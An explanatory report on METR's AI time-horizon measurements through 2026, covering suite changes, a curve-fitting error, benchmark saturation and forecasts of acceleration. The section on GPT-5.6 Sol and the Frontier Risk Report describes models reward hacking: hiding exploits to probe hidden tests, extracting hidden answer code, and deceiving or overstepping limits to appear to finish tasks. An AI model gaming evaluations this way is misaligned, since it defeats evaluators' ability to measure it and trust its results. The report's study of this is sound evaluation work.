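*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post (shash42, 2025), points out that frontier models had time horizons between one and four hours during 2025, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

Failures on six tasks lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon to 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. The six, mostly cybersecurity contests, were the only tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its model on such work because hacking skills are dangerous. If so, the horizon partly reflected that choice.

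The same weakness would let a developer raise its score. METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and those between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning projects. A company could buy or generate practice problems of those kinds without seeing METR's own. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Developers have good commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI has said that it does so for its Codex models.

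As a rough calculation, fourteen tasks between one and four hours is seven per doubling of task length. If a model solved everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond, each extra task it solved would lengthen the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. Two would lengthen it by about 22%, more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead over GPT-5. METR's weighting of task families changes the exact figures, but practice on one subject could easily produce a difference of that size between two models.

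The post also argues that the method almost guarantees an exponential trend. Its author could reproduce the straight line on the logarithmic graph using only each model's overall success rate and the same steepness for every curve. A reader made the same point by noting that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of the suite and o3 on 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times as long.

A METR employee replied under *How to game the METR plot* by fitting a different, deliberately crude curve, which still gave exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate, so that a few more percentage points mean success on tasks twice as long. The trend therefore depends on measuring difficulty in human time, but the S-shaped curve does not create it. Another reader estimated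 horizons without assuming any particular curve and found wider intervals but a similar slope. These results left the choice of topics as a more serious concern than the choice of curve.

Kwa, one of the paper's main researchers, largely agreed about the tasks. In a reply under the post, Kwa listed their limited number and range among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. Kwa wrote in the January note that 170 tasks had been enough at first, but the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. Kwa added that METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training to avoid overstating real ability, which is hard.

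The long-run slope, which Kwa still defends, is based on six years of models and on tasks that take from seconds to hours, so 14 tasks could not have produced it. But acceleration is a change from that slope, and in 2025 the evidence for such a change came mostly from models whose horizons fell within the range those 14 tasks cover. Reinforcement learning made those models more capable, but it may also have widened the gap between METR's tasks and real work, and the graph can't separate the two effects.

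## The change of task suite and software in early 2026

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced the task suite behind its graph with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and moved its tests to different software at the same time. METR needed more long tasks to measure models like Claude Opus 4.5. But switching tests partway through a series can change the slope of the trend line even if the pace of progress stays the same, so how well the graph tracks progress now depends partly on how METR joined the old results to the new ones.

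### The new suite

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, compared with 170 in TH1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and left 102 unchanged, so 45% of the tasks in TH1.1 are identical to those in TH1. The added tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the 2025 paper, and they passed its quality checks only later. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human time and 13 have both. METR usually changed or dropped a task because the description was confusing, the scoring code had errors, or agents could easily pass it by reward hacking.

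The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which improved the estimates most for models with the longest horizons. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. GPT-5's upper limit remained about four times its lower limit, probably because a horizon of two to four hours depends less on the longest tasks.

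TH1.1 had more long tasks than TH1 for testing the best models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, one fewer than in TH1, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, have an estimated time. So roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time, compared with five in six of the long ones.

### Which horizons moved

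METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 horizon. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Some models had been so far behind the frontier at release that a new estimate was unlikely to affect the trend. The number of record-setting models in the data fell from 17 to 11.

These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, of seven of the re-estimated models:

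| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

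Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, though the new estimate for the later GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, is just below its old lower limit of 4.0. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance differences between runs.

The new suite also changes the apparent progress between models. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the first version's under TH1, but the two are level under TH1.1, which removes eight months of measured progress. Repairs to faulty tasks may explain part of the increase in GPT-5's horizon under TH1.1. METR had found in November 2025 that leaving out seven such tasks lengthened it by 28%.

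### Why the line became steeper

A uniform change in every horizon would not have affected the slope, but here the oldest models' horizons fell and the newest models' rose. A fitted line responds to one point's movement as follows:

change in slope = d × (t − t̄) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

Here d is how far the point moves, in doublings, t is the model's release date, and t̄ is the average release date of all the models in the fit. The sum in the denominator runs over all the models. The line gets steeper when an early point falls, because d and t − t̄ are both negative and their product is positive, and when a late point rises, because both are positive. A point near the average date has almost no effect on the slope, even if it moves far.

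The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart. Between the two models, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times under TH1, or once every 172 days, and 6.5 times under TH1.1, or once every 151 days. About four fifths of the extra growth came from TH1.1's lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest came from its higher estimate for Opus 4.5. So progress between 2023 and 2025 looked faster mostly because METR had lowered its estimate for a model that was almost three years old.

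### Joining the two suites

METR could not compare the suites over the whole period, because it had no TH1.1 horizons for models released before 2023. Instead, it combined the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The table lists the doubling times in days that METR calculated in January, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
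|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, with TH1 values before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling time for the whole period is about 196 days under both suites, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have the same horizons in both fits. Their release dates are the furthest from the average, so they keep the early end of the trend line in place. The GPT-4 versions are much nearer the middle of the period, so their lower horizons affect the slope less.

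The weakness of this splice is that the older models might also have had shorter horizons on the new tasks. METR did not test this, but the effect on the long-run trend would probably be small. GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 alone give a doubling time of about 187 days. If GPT-2's horizon had fallen by 35%, as the first GPT-4's did, the doubling time would be about 179 days.

The splice has more effect on the shape of the line. Under TH1, the horizon grew ninefold in one year, from GPT-3.5's 36 seconds to the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, doubling every 115 days. In the combined series, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, so the doubling time for the same year is 144 days. Progress therefore looks slower just before the join and faster after it, as it would if the trend had changed in 2023. METR noted that the combined line fits the data slightly less well than the old one. METR's measurements page still has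 a separate TH1 series, covering models up to November 2025, so readers can see the record without the join.

The shorter periods contain no TH1 values, so the splice cannot affect them. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. This 21% reduction means 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes it as progress 20% more rapid. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises annual growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. Estimates at the start of this period also fell, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from May 2024, going from 9.2 minutes under TH1 to about 5 under TH1.1.

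TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval shows how far the doubling time might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks came from TH1, counting the updated ones, the doubling time should have moved less.

Some of the difference may arise because the two fits use partly different sets of models. In January, METR had no TH1.1 horizon for Grok 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had raised the TH1 record by about 16% and 25% respectively. Leaving out small gains like these late in the series tends to make the fitted line steeper. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new series on 3 February.

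The start date affects the doubling time more than the suite does. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44% under TH1 and by 55% under TH1.1. The old data therefore already contained evidence of faster growth since 2024, and the new suite strengthened it. In the first version of its 2025 paper, METR found that growth since 2023 was within 11% of the whole-period rate. By January 2026, growth since 2023 was 18% faster than the whole-period rate under TH1 and 50% faster under TH1.1.

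Some outside readers treated the update as confirmation that progress had accelerated. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months, the midpoint between 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 and 3 months for models from 2025 alone. In METR's table, those rates match the fits that start in 2023 and 2024, so the post seems to have dated both periods a year late. It still predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly.

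### The same year with a different ending

The new suite shortened the doubling time fitted to the trend since 2023, but lengthened the one calculated from two record-setting models, o3 and Opus 4.5. Many readers in 2025 calculated doubling times from two models in this way. Opus 4.5 came out 222 days after o3. Under TH1 its horizon was 3.07 times as long as o3's, which is 1.62 doublings, or one every 137 days. Under TH1.1 it was 2.64 times as long, which is 1.40 doublings, or one every 158 days.

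Both calculations are correct. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% with the new suite, but o3's rose by 29%, so the ratio between the two horizons shrank. A two-model calculation uses only those models' horizons, while a fitted line also uses the GPT-4 models, whose horizons fell.

Splitting the 222 days at GPT-5's release makes the difference more striking:

| Period in 2025 | Days | Doubling time under TH1 | Doubling time under TH1.1 |
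|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 days | 158 days |

Under TH1, progress was slow until August and then twice as fast, so in November 2025 Opus 4.5 could look like the start of a new acceleration. That pattern disappeared ten weeks later, when METR changed the tasks. Under TH1.1, progress was faster until August and then slowed.

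When progress is measured by comparing two models, an error in either model's time horizon changes the result, and over a shorter period the error is larger relative to the measured gain. If one horizon is 55% too high, the count of doublings is off by 0.63. That is more than the whole gain measured from o3 to GPT-5 under TH1, but only a tenth of the gain from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 under TH1.1. A fit over many models is less affected by an error in any one horizon, but it reacts more slowly when the pace really changes.

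### From Vivaria to Inspect

Until 2026 METR ran its tests on Vivaria, a web application it built in 2023. Vivaria starts a separate computing environment for each task, runs an agent inside it and records everything the agent does. TH1.1 uses Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that many other evaluators use. In Vivaria's documentation, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new features. METR has since built its own cloud platform on Inspect and called the framework "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a comment that AISI published.

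The software could affect a model's score because it comes with its own scaffold, prompts and tools. To measure this, METR used both systems to run five models on the TH1 tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
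| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

All these differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, but the intervals aren't the right comparison here because they allow for a different choice of tasks, and this test used the same tasks in both systems. METR therefore also used a paired test, which compares a model's success rates on each task in the two systems, so that task difficulty cancels out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them.

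The paired test found no significant difference for the other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its horizon was 34% longer in Inspect. A horizon can apparently change by a third without any reliable change in the underlying success rates. METR ran the same kind of test on each task, pooling the models. Models scored higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only 3 tasks, about as many as chance would produce. METR also examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no pattern.

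On the new tasks, the three models had almost the same horizons in Vivaria and Inspect. For o3, this suggests that the new tasks caused nearly all of the rise from 94 minutes to 121. Changing only the tasks lengthened its horizon to 116 minutes, and then moving from Vivaria to Inspect added 3 more. If METR had changed the software first, however, o3's horizon would have dropped to 78 minutes and then risen to 119 with the new tasks. So the two effects cannot be separated exactly, and part of each is due to chance.

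The change of software did not contribute to the 35% drop in the first GPT-4's estimated time horizon. METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before OpenAI withdrew it, so the drop came from the tasks and from chance. The change of software also had no effect on the estimate for o1-preview, the other model that METR tested this way.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

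Readers had also asked whether METR underestimated models by using its own plain scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, the products in which their models usually write software. If these products gave newer models a much longer horizon, METR's latest estimates would be too low and an acceleration could go unnoticed.

In a February 2026 note for METR, one of its researchers tested this on the new suite. METR had already run Opus 4.5 in ReAct, its simple scaffold, and GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, which METR built for o1-preview, the model rates several possible actions before each step. The researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When Claude Code or Codex did much worse on a task, the researcher read the transcripts to check whether METR's set-up was the cause. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct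 answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored those runs.

In METR's bootstrap, Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled data sets, which is nearly a tie. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of them, so GPT-5 probably did somewhat worse in Codex, OpenAI's own product, though the difference is not statistically significant.

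One concern was that the commercial scaffolds might use up their token allowance faster. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5's results had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. In other tests, however, AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes both how capable agents appear and how fast the frontier seems to move.

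The transcripts suggest that the products gave no advantage because they were designed for users who check on the work, and nobody does so in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more if asked. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automatic script that did not print the results.

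This evidence covers only two models. The researcher cautioned that METR's connection to the two products was still rough and that the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex might do better there, though they doubted the gain would be more than twofold. A twofold gain would still equal several months of progress on the graph. But earlier trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code, and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, had shown no major improvement either. METR's preliminary results also indicated that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which is a reason to choose a scaffold for each model instead of using one for all.

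### The curve-fitting mistake

METR changed the published horizons again on 3 March 2026, this time because of an error in its own code. The code should have chosen each model's horizon h and steepness β purely by how well they fitted its results. Instead, as Alexander Barry explains in a note for METR, it maximised this quantity:

C × (fit to the data) − β²

The second term is a penalty on steep curves, which statisticians call regularization. The constant C sets how much weight the data get relative to the penalty. METR had set C to 10, low enough that the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. It now sets C to 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

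Flattening a curve makes a strong model's horizon too long and tends to make a weak model's too short. The data constrain the curve most where the suite has many tasks, so the curve pivots around that region. A strong model's 50% point lies beyond it, among the few longest tasks, where a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's 50% point lies on the other side, among shorter tasks, where a flatter curve tends to reach 50% at a shorter length. The penalty also lowered the 80% horizons of models in general.

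Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added on 20 February, shows this. Its first published horizons were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.53. After the correction, they were 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.60. The two curves cross at tasks of roughly 2 hours 40 minutes, where both give the model about a 70% chance of success. The old curve overestimated the model's chance of success on longer tasks and underestimated it on shorter ones.

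The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. Because the mistake had lengthened the newest horizons most, it also made the trend too steep. METR published both sets of January doubling times before it found the mistake, so both are probably a little too short. If the correction had cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the first GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them would have risen from 151 days to about 159.

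The correction matters more to readers following the latest estimate. The difference between 14.5 hours and 12 hours is about a quarter of a doubling, or about 24 days of progress at the rate since 2024. Barry warns that results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure. Opus 4.6 was then the model closest to that limit, so the data constrained its curve least.

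### No fixed rule for choosing tasks

METR concedes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating a task pool without "a rigid selection criteria". METR had described its principles for choosing tasks, including in the 2025 paper, its guidance for outsiders who submit tasks, and its comparison of domains, but two people following them could still pick different tasks. METR judged the new suite better overall and worth the small change in what it measures. A week before the release, Kwa had written in a note for METR that the distribution was "not super well-defined", so different reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

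Nguyen and Fithian define a model's 50% horizon as the human time at which the model would succeed on half of the tasks drawn from a particular distribution. Changing the distribution therefore changes the quantity itself, however precisely METR measures it. The bootstrap does not account for this change because it resamples only the tasks METR chose, not the kinds of task it left out.

TH1.1 gives HCAST more weight than TH1 did. HCAST now supplies 157 of the 228 tasks, or 69%, up from 57%, while SWAA still has 66. RE-Bench, the set of machine learning projects, has gone from seven tasks to five. Even a small group of tasks can affect the estimates. Barry re-estimated every model for METR without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and include all five RE-Bench tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours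 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its projects, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other tasks that involve improving a score step by step. Barry therefore thought that the scores were genuine and that the result mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon estimate. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

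## Models outrun the longest tasks, February to October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, one week after METR began using its enlarged suite, and the model could already do most of the suite's longest tasks. Evaluators call this saturation, when models solve nearly all of a suite and the results no longer show how capable they are. By May METR was warning readers not to trust any time horizon above 16 hours. In June its time horizon estimates for one OpenAI model differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how it treated cheating.

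### Why the upper bound disappears

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to computer science, to show how an ordinary benchmark saturates. The best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't get much higher without cheating.

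A time horizon has no such ceiling, because METR reads it off a fitted curve that continues past the longest task in the suite, which takes people about 30 hours. As models improve, the estimate rises, but fewer tasks constrain it. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Those results are almost no help in determining whether its horizon is 10 hours or 40.

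Rearranging METR's formula shows how sensitive the estimate becomes to a model's success rate. The horizon equals t × odds^(1/β), where t is a task length and the odds are the model's odds of success at that length. The table gives the horizon for different success rates on eight-hour tasks, assuming β is 0.6, about the value for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
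| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |
| 90% | 312 hours |

With 20 such tasks, a gain of ten percentage points means two more successes, which add 8 hours at the top of the table and 231 hours at the bottom. In practice METR fits β at the same time and uses every task, so the exact figures would differ, but the estimate still rises steeply with each added success once a model has few failures left.

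Opus 4.6 was already in this range. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed METR's estimate before its March correction from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

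The width of the interval matters a great deal for measuring acceleration. Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 to 12 hours in that time means a doubling every 58 days, far faster than any earlier trend. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval would mean almost no progress between the two models, and the top would mean a doubling every 20 days. Comparing models on the same tasks usually cancels much of the error, but it cancels less here because the newer model's result depends on long tasks that barely affected the older one's.

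### Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, at 16 hours or more and called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so solving one more of them raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR described these measurements as "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage" and stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

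If the horizon was about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, it doubled at least once every 80 days over the four and a half months between them. Even 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, would mean it doubled every 175 days, somewhat faster than the seven-month trend.

But a series of lower bounds can't show how quickly horizons are growing. Suppose a model released in August had a true horizon of 64 hours. METR could have reported only that its horizon was also at least 16 hours, so two doublings in four months would look like no progress on a graph. Saturation therefore hides any acceleration at the point when models are good enough to cause one.

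The 80% horizon partly avoids the problem because, for these models, it still falls among tasks of an hour or two, and the suite has plenty of those. A comment in the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the view that the 50% horizon has mostly saturated, while the 80% horizon is a bit over an hour for the best public models and probably a bit below two hours for the best internal ones. The 80% horizon can therefore stay useful for somewhat longer, but it still depends on long tasks, since results on those also shift the fitted value.

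### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

Reward hacking made the shortage of long tasks much worse. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its simple scaffold. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

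METR calculated the horizon three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. Depending on how cheating is counted, the same runs therefore support either no progress since February or a gain of more than four doublings. Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success instead of failure had raised its time horizon by half a doubling.

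Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may simply have found the shortcut first. Counting it as a success assumes the model could have done it honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It probably also makes the model look more capable than it is, if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

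METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. METR says that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved hacking the evaluation or some other cheating. Those models were from early 2026, and METR has not given a comparable figure for Sol.

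Rejecting even 16% of successes can change the horizon a lot near the top of the suite. If a model appears to succeed on 70% of eight-hour tasks and reviewers reject 16% of those successes, its success rate falls to about 59%. With β at 0.6, its horizon drops from 33 hours to about 14. A reviewer who misses half of the cheating, or a change in the prompt's wording that makes the model cheat less, could then change the horizon by more than a new model does. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often models cheat.

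With no robust horizon for Sol, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and it did not think Sol could fully automate AI research. Those judgments may well have been right, but measuring Sol was meant to check whether the old trend still held, and METR had to assume that it roughly did in order to interpret the measurement. If a takeoff had begun that spring, the trend would have been misleading.

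### Reading the steeper line

Long before the Sol result, people were arguing about what the recent points meant. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published the week after METR's Opus 4.6 estimate, said the result had turned the dial "from feverish to panicked". Lee was more careful and thought nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

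The February forum post that put growth at ten times a year described the acceleration as real but temporary, because companies would run out of room to expand reinforcement learning. If such training takes 1% of a company's computing budget, two tenfold increases bring it to 100%, after which it can grow only as fast as the budget. The author thought companies could keep up the fast scaling for perhaps another year and that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2027.

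On this account, models would keep their gains even after the pace fell back. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave models with horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, a lead of roughly two years at the old pace. Companies got that lead without increasing their computing power any faster than before. The author also considered what would happen if the fast pace lasted through 2027. Models in early 2028 would then have horizons of about six months, might double the speed of companies' research, and would begin to accelerate the trend further.

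The author expected 2026 to provide good evidence for one of these two possibilities over the other. The horizons METR had measured by April provided some evidence, since they showed no slowdown. After that the suite was saturated, so the graph could not be used to tell whether the slowdown had begun for most of the year in which the post expected it to begin.

The post had cited the Epoch Capabilities Index as a cross-check. Epoch AI builds this score from many benchmarks, and it also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), doubts that such agreement is strong evidence. Lewis argues that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another but doesn't show how many times better, which a scale must do to answer questions about acceleration. Both measures could share the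 same distortion. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they are measured in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the test. How far they avoid it depends on whether the unit keeps that meaning as tasks get longer.

### Cotra's revised forecast

On 14 January Cotra had published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest horizon measured by then was Opus 4.5's five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have reached a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra set the median higher than the trend because growth might have sped up.

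Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had achieved half the forecast increase in 2.5 months, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that after ten more months agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if time horizons that long could be measured.

Time horizons would have to double every 5.8 months to go from 5 hours in November 2025 to the forecast 24 at the end of 2026, and every three months to reach the forecast 100. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have to double every 3.5 months to reach 100, the same pace as in the February post. So Cotra was forecasting that the fast pace would continue, not that it would increase. Lee also started from 12 hours but used the older rate of one doubling every six or seven months, which gave 40-hour tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

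Cotra gave more weight to the 14 solved tasks and to projects outside METR's suite than to the 12-hour figure, which came from few tasks, many of them with estimated human times. Agents had written a C compiler and a web browser and ported a large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had very precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work, well above what METR had measured on its less precisely specified tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind, after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did better than its author expected and Opus 4.6 then exceeded the raised expectations.

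### Do month-long tasks exist?

Cotra also questioned whether the time horizon would still mean anything at that length. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and people can't usefully split the work because each step depends on what the last one revealed. Writing a simple browser game takes a day and has separate parts, but the parts keep affecting each other, so one person working alone is probably still fastest. On a month-long project, though, a team can write a design document, split the work into tickets and have several people build different pieces at once. Projects that take years of labour are nearly always divided this way.

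If so, most long tasks are collections of shorter ones, and those that can't be split, such as a mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture, are rare. METR has a rule against counting easily split work as long. If it applied that rule strictly to month-long software projects, it would have few tasks to put in a suite.

It would also change what a rising line means. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and keeping records while others did the pieces. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without any speed-up in AI research, simply because the models had passed the length beyond which work can be split into shorter tasks.

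Cotra doubted that this would fully work. People on large projects benefit from an overall understanding that tickets don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without it might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and very patient, so they could do far more documentation and planning than human teams do, and Cotra expected the approach to succeed on a surprisingly large class of software projects.

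Tom Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, proposed rating a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need alone. The two are nearly the same for a bug that takes an hour. But a project that takes one person a month (160 hours) and a team a week (40 hours) would be rated at 40 hours instead of 160. METR's series would rise more slowly on that scale. Going from 1 hour to 160 hours of solo time is 7.3 doublings, but only 5.3 doublings of team time, so a doubling time of 4 months would become 5.5 months.

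That may be a better measure of how hard a task is, but it would be harder to collect. METR would have to hire whole teams or guess how well a project can be divided among people, and the result would depend on the team's size and skill.

### The cost of longer tasks

In April, outside critics argued that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models that any user could tell apart, and that METR should add many more tasks, particularly ones that take people between 16 hours and five days. They thought the problem was easy to fix because METR had the money.

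The cost looks manageable. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Thirty such tasks with three attempts each would cost about $720,000. But they would take 14,400 hours of skilled work, nearly six times the total for all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper. Only about half of the attempts on METR's longer task sets had succeeded, so getting three successful times per task could take nearly twice as many hours. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, many of whom would have to leave their jobs to take part.

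Thomas Kwa made the same point from experience in his reply to the critics. METR had spent several researcher-years collecting human completion times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set was still incomplete. Kwa expected that as tasks got longer, building and timing them would become exponentially harder and the results less valid, until it was no longer worth keeping the time horizon in its original form.

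METR had already tried one shortcut, building MirrorCode with Epoch AI. In MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. Another METR researcher told the critics that MirrorCode had turned out less representative than the existing tasks, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during development.

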